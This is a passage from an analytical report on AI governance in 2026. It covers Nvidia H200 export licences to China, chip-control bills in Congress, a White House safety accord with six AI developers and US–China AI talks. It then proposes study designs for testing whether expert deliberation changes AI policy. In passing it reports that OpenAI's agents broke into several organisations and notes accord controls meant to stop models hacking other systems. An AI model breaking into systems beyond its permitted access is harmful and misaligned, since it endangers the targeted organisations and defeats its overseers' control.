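Congress had little chance to influence the January terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard from experts on China the morning after the administration signed the terms, as the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports. A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill on chip exports that the White House opposed, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

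#### How many chips went to China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). That is about 26%, but it may not be the approval rate, because some of the other applications may still have been pending.

Many of the approved chips came from AMD, though people often describe them all as its competitor Nvidia's. The 150,000 for Tencent, for example, were split evenly between the two companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also lists 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD. All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military.

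None of these chips had shipped by May. In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that H200 exports had been "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the three months to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

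Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 for each, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high.

China's government did more than America's to limit the number of H200s on the mainland. Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had supported the sale, acknowledged within days of the announcement that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

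### The reversal of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials believed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply China with restricted chips. According to Meeks, Huang accepted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Leaders of both parties in Congress called for tighter controls.

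The scandal looks like the cause, but the proposals were older. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that legislators were already moving three measures into the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. A November version would have banned the most advanced ones outright.
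- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the bill would write security requirements from the administration's H200 rule into law.

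On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three measures in the defence bill, shortly before he opened the hearing where senators questioned Huang. The hearing therefore cannot have persuaded him, although he may have acted in anticipation of it. Eastland reports that the measures had changed very little during the final negotiations. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

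The Gain AI Act is a rough comparison because it failed in the same annual bill a year earlier. Since then, the scandal had weakened Nvidia's lobbying, Mast had published the licensing records, and Republicans had lost the midterm elections, which gave them a reason to set their own terms before Democrats took over. Security deliberation produced the bills and much of their support. The scandal probably removed opposition that might otherwise have stopped them again (moderate confidence), but the election could account for some of that effect.

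The Commerce Department also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Malaysia was the main location, supplying an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power. The Trump administration had allowed these rentals to continue in May 2025 by shelving a Biden-era rule. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes the new rule of mid-November 2026, which requires overseas companies to get an American licence before leasing significant amounts of this computing power to Chinese customers. Companies that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or drop the customers.

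Officials probably needed more than three weeks to write such a rule, so the scandal explains its timing better than its content. A draft from before 29 October would confirm this.

### The White House accord

Chip controls restrain a foreign rival. The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September 2026 was supposed to restrain American developers. The one-page document has four layers:

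- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI signed the accord. (AP names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory, while Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names co-founder Greg Brockman.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different checks. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law.

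OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are poor evidence that the accord changed anything, because Altman and Amodei had promised outside evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. Nvidia and xAI would be better tests, because they had made no such well-known promise. If either appoints an outside auditor and an independent board committee in the coming months, the accord would be a plausible cause.

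The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but a voluntary accord does not exempt them from antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

So far the accord looks largely symbolic (moderate confidence). Its aims are broad, several signatories already met some of them, and none has to give up much. The accord is also consistent with what Trump says about slowing down. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, but he also said that "we have to watch it". Five days after signing the accord, he had announced a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's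 risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027.

### Talks between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing's statement called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

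The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network and Beijing had to decide whether this was a deliberate attack. Such a break-in is plausible, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into several organisations that summer. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who points out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

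Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The newer understanding covers a wider range of military decisions, but it is harder to hold either leader to it.

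Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump felt able to support the talks because he believed the United States was ahead. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### Whether rivalry makes restraint impossible

Rival governments have sometimes restrained companies, so the strict claim that they cannot is false. The United States repeatedly gave up chip sales, Biden imposed a reporting requirement on American developers, and China turned away chips that its own companies wanted.

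However, rivalry can explain most of these decisions. Chip controls are meant to slow China down, and Beijing's import limits help Huawei. Biden's reporting requirement is the exception, because it applied to leading US developers. It lasted less than 15 months and required developers to share information but not to delay their work. These decisions are therefore still consistent with the narrower claim that governments in a race are unwilling to slow their own leading developers.

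Rivalry need not permanently prevent governments from agreeing to limit AI training. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although their rivalry was at least as intense as today's rivalry over AI. Each could detect the other's explosions from a distance, whereas a training run is easier to hide, so a limit on training would need inspections or reliable records of where chips are. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act could eventually help provide those records, although its supporters mainly want to stop smuggling.

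#### Being first as a safety aim

Some people who worry about AI risk also want to win the race. They argue that if somebody is going to build extremely powerful AI, it is safer for the most careful developer or the most accountable government to build it first, and that a large lead would give the winner time to make the system safe. On this view, chip controls are a safety policy. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whose Senate testimony Albergotti quotes, thinks that without the controls China would perhaps have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

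Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, which cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if the measures that extend the lead also double enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.4. Controls may also give a rival reason to catch up by other means. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, another expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that imposing and then relaxing controls pushed China to become self-sufficient faster.

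A national lead is different from a company's lead. OpenAI's closest competitor is Anthropic, and chip controls on China do not widen the gap between them. The two companies could use America's lead to slow down only if each trusted the other to do the same or a government required both to.

The H200 decision does not fit the argument well either, because it gave up part of the American lead in computing power. Its defenders wanted a different kind of lead. Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a related argument that looser controls could make Chinese companies more dependent on American ones. That dependence might eventually give Washington influence over China, but it does not give American developers more time for safety work now.

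A government that wanted a lead for the sake of safety would need to decide how large a lead was enough and require its developers to spend the extra time on safeguards, but the White House accord does neither.

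## Study designs that would give stronger evidence

The verdicts on the H200 licences and on OpenAI's pauses each concern a single decision. Process tracing can show that an argument probably changed that decision, but not how often arguments do so or whether the case is typical. It also works poorly when several causes occur together, as they did in the summer of 2026. Comparing many decisions can help if some decision-makers took part in deliberation and other, similar ones did not.

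The second group matters because opinions also change for other reasons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulating AI rose from 56% of local policymakers in 2022 to 74% in 2023. A charity that had briefed some of these officials between the two surveys could have reported an 18-point rise in support even if its briefings had no effect.

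### Experiments with mayors and cities

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives advice, so those who receive it and those who don't should otherwise differ only by chance. The researchers need a list of decision-makers, control over who gets the advice, and a way to measure what everyone did afterward.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind residents to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials in which such letters had increased payment, with a main estimate of 12%, and explained which wording worked, such as stating the deadline, mentioning possible fines and saying that most people pay on time.

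Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10 percentage points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and keen mayors were probably more likely both to attend and to send letters. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all invited mayors with those not invited, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who did not attend. An effect of 10.3 points on those who attended corresponds to about 4 points across all invited mayors (10.3 × 0.38 ≈ 3.9).

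The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that some mayors responded simply to hearing about the letters, rather than to the evidence that the letters worked.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) found that evidence made less difference. It followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had tested changes to letters, emails and other messages. City staff had helped design the trials, yet the cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25% of those that appeared to do worse than the alternative.

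The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent a similar message. Cities kept the change in 14 of the 21 trials that modified an existing message (67%), but in only 6 of the 52 that created a new one (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, while somebody has to arrange for a new letter to go out again. Whether a trial used an existing message was not randomised, so other differences may contribute, though the gap also appeared between trials within the same city.

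These results apply only partly to AI. A mayor could send reminder letters cheaply, without worrying that a neighbouring town would gain an advantage. A developer that delays a model may lose customers, and a legislator needs other people's votes. A similar session about an AI decision with these obstacles would probably have a smaller effect, although a year of work by an expert panel might have a larger effect than a 45-minute session.

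The finding about inertia may apply better to AI developers. If it does, they should be more willing to add a test to an existing release review than to set up a new committee. Researchers could check this by listing every recommendation outside evaluators have made to developers and recording which ones the developers adopted.

### Experiments with legislators

Researchers have already run an experiment on AI policy with legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*) emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each to receive a story about AI, expert information, or only background on the organisation that sent the email. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

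Compared with the background email, emails with stories increased engagement by 34%, and emails with expert information increased it by 28%. "Engagement" meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment measured attention and not votes. Researchers could use legislative records to check which of the offices emailed later sponsored AI bills. But one email from late 2021 is unlikely to have had a detectable effect, given everything legislators have since heard about AI.

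In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a stronger method, which he used in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random. That gives about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 900 without. Researchers can compare a legislator's position on the briefed bills with the same person's position on the others, so the comparison isn't skewed by some legislators being more open to advice.

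The best-documented briefings on catastrophic AI risk did not use random selection. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs British parliamentarians on the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asks them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The assessment declares a conflict of interest because its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

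That is a high rate, but politicians who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, and there is no comparison group of similar politicians whom ControlAI did not invite. Signing a statement is also easier than voting against one's party. ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

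ControlAI could run a better test at little extra cost. It cannot meet every MP at once, so it could draw lots to decide whom to invite to briefings first, then compare them with those still waiting. If the first group voted for binding rules more often, that would be good evidence of influence. If they signed more statements but voted no differently from the others, the briefings would have produced mostly symbolic support.

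The number of MPs limits what such a study can detect. If 10% of the waiting MPs would back an amendment and an invitation raised this to 20%, the study would need about 200 MPs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the invitation raised support only to 15%, the study would need about 680 in each group, but the House of Commons has 650 members in total.

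The briefed and waiting groups would also influence each other. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that interest "spread from parliamentarian to parliamentarian". This would make the waiting group more like the briefed one, so comparing them would understate the effect of the briefings.

There are too few frontier developers for an experiment on major releases, but each developer makes many smaller decisions, such as which training environments to approve. It could send a random half of the proposals to an outside reviewer before deciding, and publish how many it changed or rejected in each half.

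### Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not

When researchers cannot randomly choose which companies make a promise, they can compare companies that made it with companies that did not. The scores below are invented.

| Group | Score before signing | Score after signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Other companies | 35 | 50 | +15 |

The signatories improved by 20 points, but the other companies improved by 15 without promising anything, so the estimated effect of the promise is 20 − 15 = 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

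Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the signatories' head start of five points, but not the bias that arises if companies sign because they are already improving faster. For example, a company that has just hired a large safety team may sign because it knows it will soon meet the terms. The estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the promise.

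Earlier scores can test that assumption. If signatories' scores rose from 30 to 40 in the year before they signed, while the others' rose from 30 to 35, the signatories were already gaining five points more per year. The promise would then explain none of the difference. Companies that never signed may also copy those that did, which makes the promise look less effective than it was.

Researchers would need compliance scores for both signatories and non-signatories from at least two dates before the signing. The published scores cover mainly signatories, and signing might raise a company's score only by leading the company to disclose more. Tests that outsiders can run themselves, such as trying known jailbreaks on each model, would avoid this disclosure problem.

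Comparing the practices each company promised to improve with similar practices it made no promise about would also help. If signatories improved only on the promised practices, a general culture of caution could not explain the difference. Equal improvement on both would be evidence against the promise having had an effect. Even if only the promised practices improved, a company may have promised only what it already planned to do. The Seoul commitments also have just 20 signatories, so one company that gained 40 points would raise the group's average by two.

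### Following words from testimony into law

Legislatures and agencies often publish a draft, the comments on it and the final version. Researchers can use software to search these documents for text reuse, meaning wording that moved from one into another:

1. Collect the draft, all testimony and submissions, and the final text, with their dates.
2. Set aside phrases that already appear in the draft, in older laws or in many submissions.
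3. Find distinctive runs of words, perhaps eight or more, that one submission shares with the final text.
4. Check whether the new words changed a duty, deadline or threshold.
5. Repeat the search with submissions to an unrelated consultation, to see how many matches occur by chance.

Matching words do not prove influence. An official and a commenter may have copied the same earlier source, or the official may have privately asked a friendly group to propose wording the agency had already chosen. A drafter may also borrow a phrase for a rule that was coming anyway, as Wiener may have done with the expert report's wording in SB 53.

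Influence can also leave no matching words in the final text, as when an agency deletes a clause because a company objected to it. A good study would therefore record deletions too, and check who had asked for them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the material for a study of whether public comments change the results of federal consultations about AI. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 of these consultations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research, at least in public comments. The paper did not test whether the comments changed the results.

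The study also included only consultations that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. That suits its purpose, but a study of influence would need to include consultations that led to no response as well.

An agency's reference to a comment is not reliable evidence that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies often cite rejected comments to build a record they can defend in court.

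Better evidence of influence would be a binding duty that changed in response to one commenter's specific request, made after the draft appeared. If agencies mostly accepted requests that matched their earlier plans, the consultation probably changed little.

### Recording predictions in advance

Once people know what happened, they can usually make their preferred explanation fit. Recording their predictions first prevents this. For their study of US cities, DellaVigna and colleagues ran a forecasting survey called *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022). The forecasters came close on the overall adoption rate, predicting 32%. But they expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, and the actual gap was 55. Without the survey, many of them might have said afterwards that the importance of inertia was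 obvious.

A decision in early 2027 would suit this method. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report by around 1 February. Before the report appears, each side would record its prediction of whether Trump will impose a new binding safety duty on frontier developers by 31 July 2027, by executive order or by signing a law.

| Explanation | Prediction for 31 July 2027 |
|---|---|
| Reasons change the decision | A binding duty with a specific term that the force proposed and the White House had not already planned |
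| Deliberation is symbolic | Praise for the report, but only voluntary measures or terms that developers already meet |
| Competition decides | No duty that slows American developers, unless China accepts a similar one |
| An incident decides | A duty only after a new serious incident, aimed at the failure that caused it |

The table leaves out slow changes in ideas, which can't be tested in six months. The test result would have to be discarded if the task force recommended only voluntary measures, because Trump could then follow its advice without imposing a duty.

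Predictions are most useful as probabilities. In an invented example, people who believe in the force's influence might give a 40% chance that a duty matching its advice will appear, while sceptics give 10%. If the duty appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4, and someone who started with 20% confidence in the force's influence should move to 50%. If it does not appear, the ratio is 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67, and confidence should fall to 14%. That result would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because even the believers thought the duty was unlikely.

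The main threat to this design is that the two sides could dispute what happened. Trump might sign an order with no penalties, and people would disagree about whether it was binding. An incident in March would also make it hard to say what caused a duty imposed in April. Both sides should therefore agree on definitions in advance and name a neutral person to apply them. One test would not settle their disagreement, but twenty would show whose explanation predicts better.

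### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Comparing AI with other technologies can show the conditions under which a pause has worked. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

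The case that deliberation influenced scientists is strong for the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists appear to have widely observed it, even though being first mattered to their careers. No accident had forced them to stop, whereas OpenAI's training pauses each followed an incident. Other biologists' concerns had also persuaded Paul Berg to postpone an experiment he had planned in 1971.

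But the conditions differed from those of frontier AI in 2026.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Mostly academic laboratories | Private companies |
| Who paid | Mostly public funders, which could attach rules to grants | Investors and customers |
| Commercial stakes | No products yet | Large revenues and planned share sales |
| Scope of the pause | Named types of experiment | Often all training above some level, or whatever a company chooses |
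| Chance of discovery | Scientists needed to publish their results | Companies can keep training runs secret |
| How it would end | A meeting within months, then shared rules | Usually the developer's own judgement |

The most important difference may be that NIH funded the research and could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government, cloud provider or chip supplier that refused computing power to a developer that ignored a pause.

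Asilomar is also famous because it worked, and we can't tell from one success which of these conditions was necessary. In the related field of gene editing, an international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until safety questions were settled, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so. A proper study would list every technology for which scientists publicly asked for a pause, and record the conditions in each case before checking whether the pause held. If pauses held about as often in secretive commercial fields as in public science, Asilomar would be more encouraging for AI. The list would be short, though, and the cases would differ in many ways.

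### The records that would help most

Researchers usually lack one simple fact about a decision, which is what the decision-makers planned to do before anyone advised them. Developers could supply it with three kinds of record:

- **Minutes of release decisions.** These would give the planned date and safeguards before the safety review, the options that leaders considered, the advice they received and the final decision.
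- **A log of policy changes.** This would show the old and new wording, the reason for the change and the date on which somebody first proposed it. An early date could show that a company had planned to weaken a rule before the event that it later cited as the reason.
- **Reasons for overriding advice.** Whenever leaders rejected a recommendation from safety staff, a board committee or an outside evaluator, they would have to explain why in writing.

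SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their reasons for important changes to their safety plans. Legislators could extend it to require developers to publish when each change was first proposed and to keep minutes for ten years, as California will require of AI auditors. To keep the minutes confidential, a developer could deposit a time-stamped copy with an auditor, who would publish only how many recommendations leaders had accepted, changed or rejected. Disclosing that leaders had rejected three of 14 recommendations, for example, would tell rivals little.

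Love's findings suggest that people who must give reasons may write them for a judge. A company could keep bland minutes or send the real discussion through its lawyers, whose advice even METR's team at Anthropic cannot see. The law could require a factual record separate from legal advice, and auditors could compare a sample of minutes with emails from the same week. Legislators could also limit the use of these records in lawsuits, which would encourage candour but might deprive accident victims of evidence they need.

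Even without a law, auditors could ask for a contractual right to see the minutes and say publicly if a developer refuses. Governments could likewise record what advisers recommended on each chip licence and any reasons officials had for deciding otherwise.

The easiest improvement would be for a developer to deposit its planned release date and list of safeguards before each safety review begins. If the review then delayed the model or added a safeguard, outsiders could eventually see the change without relying on the company's account of its motives.
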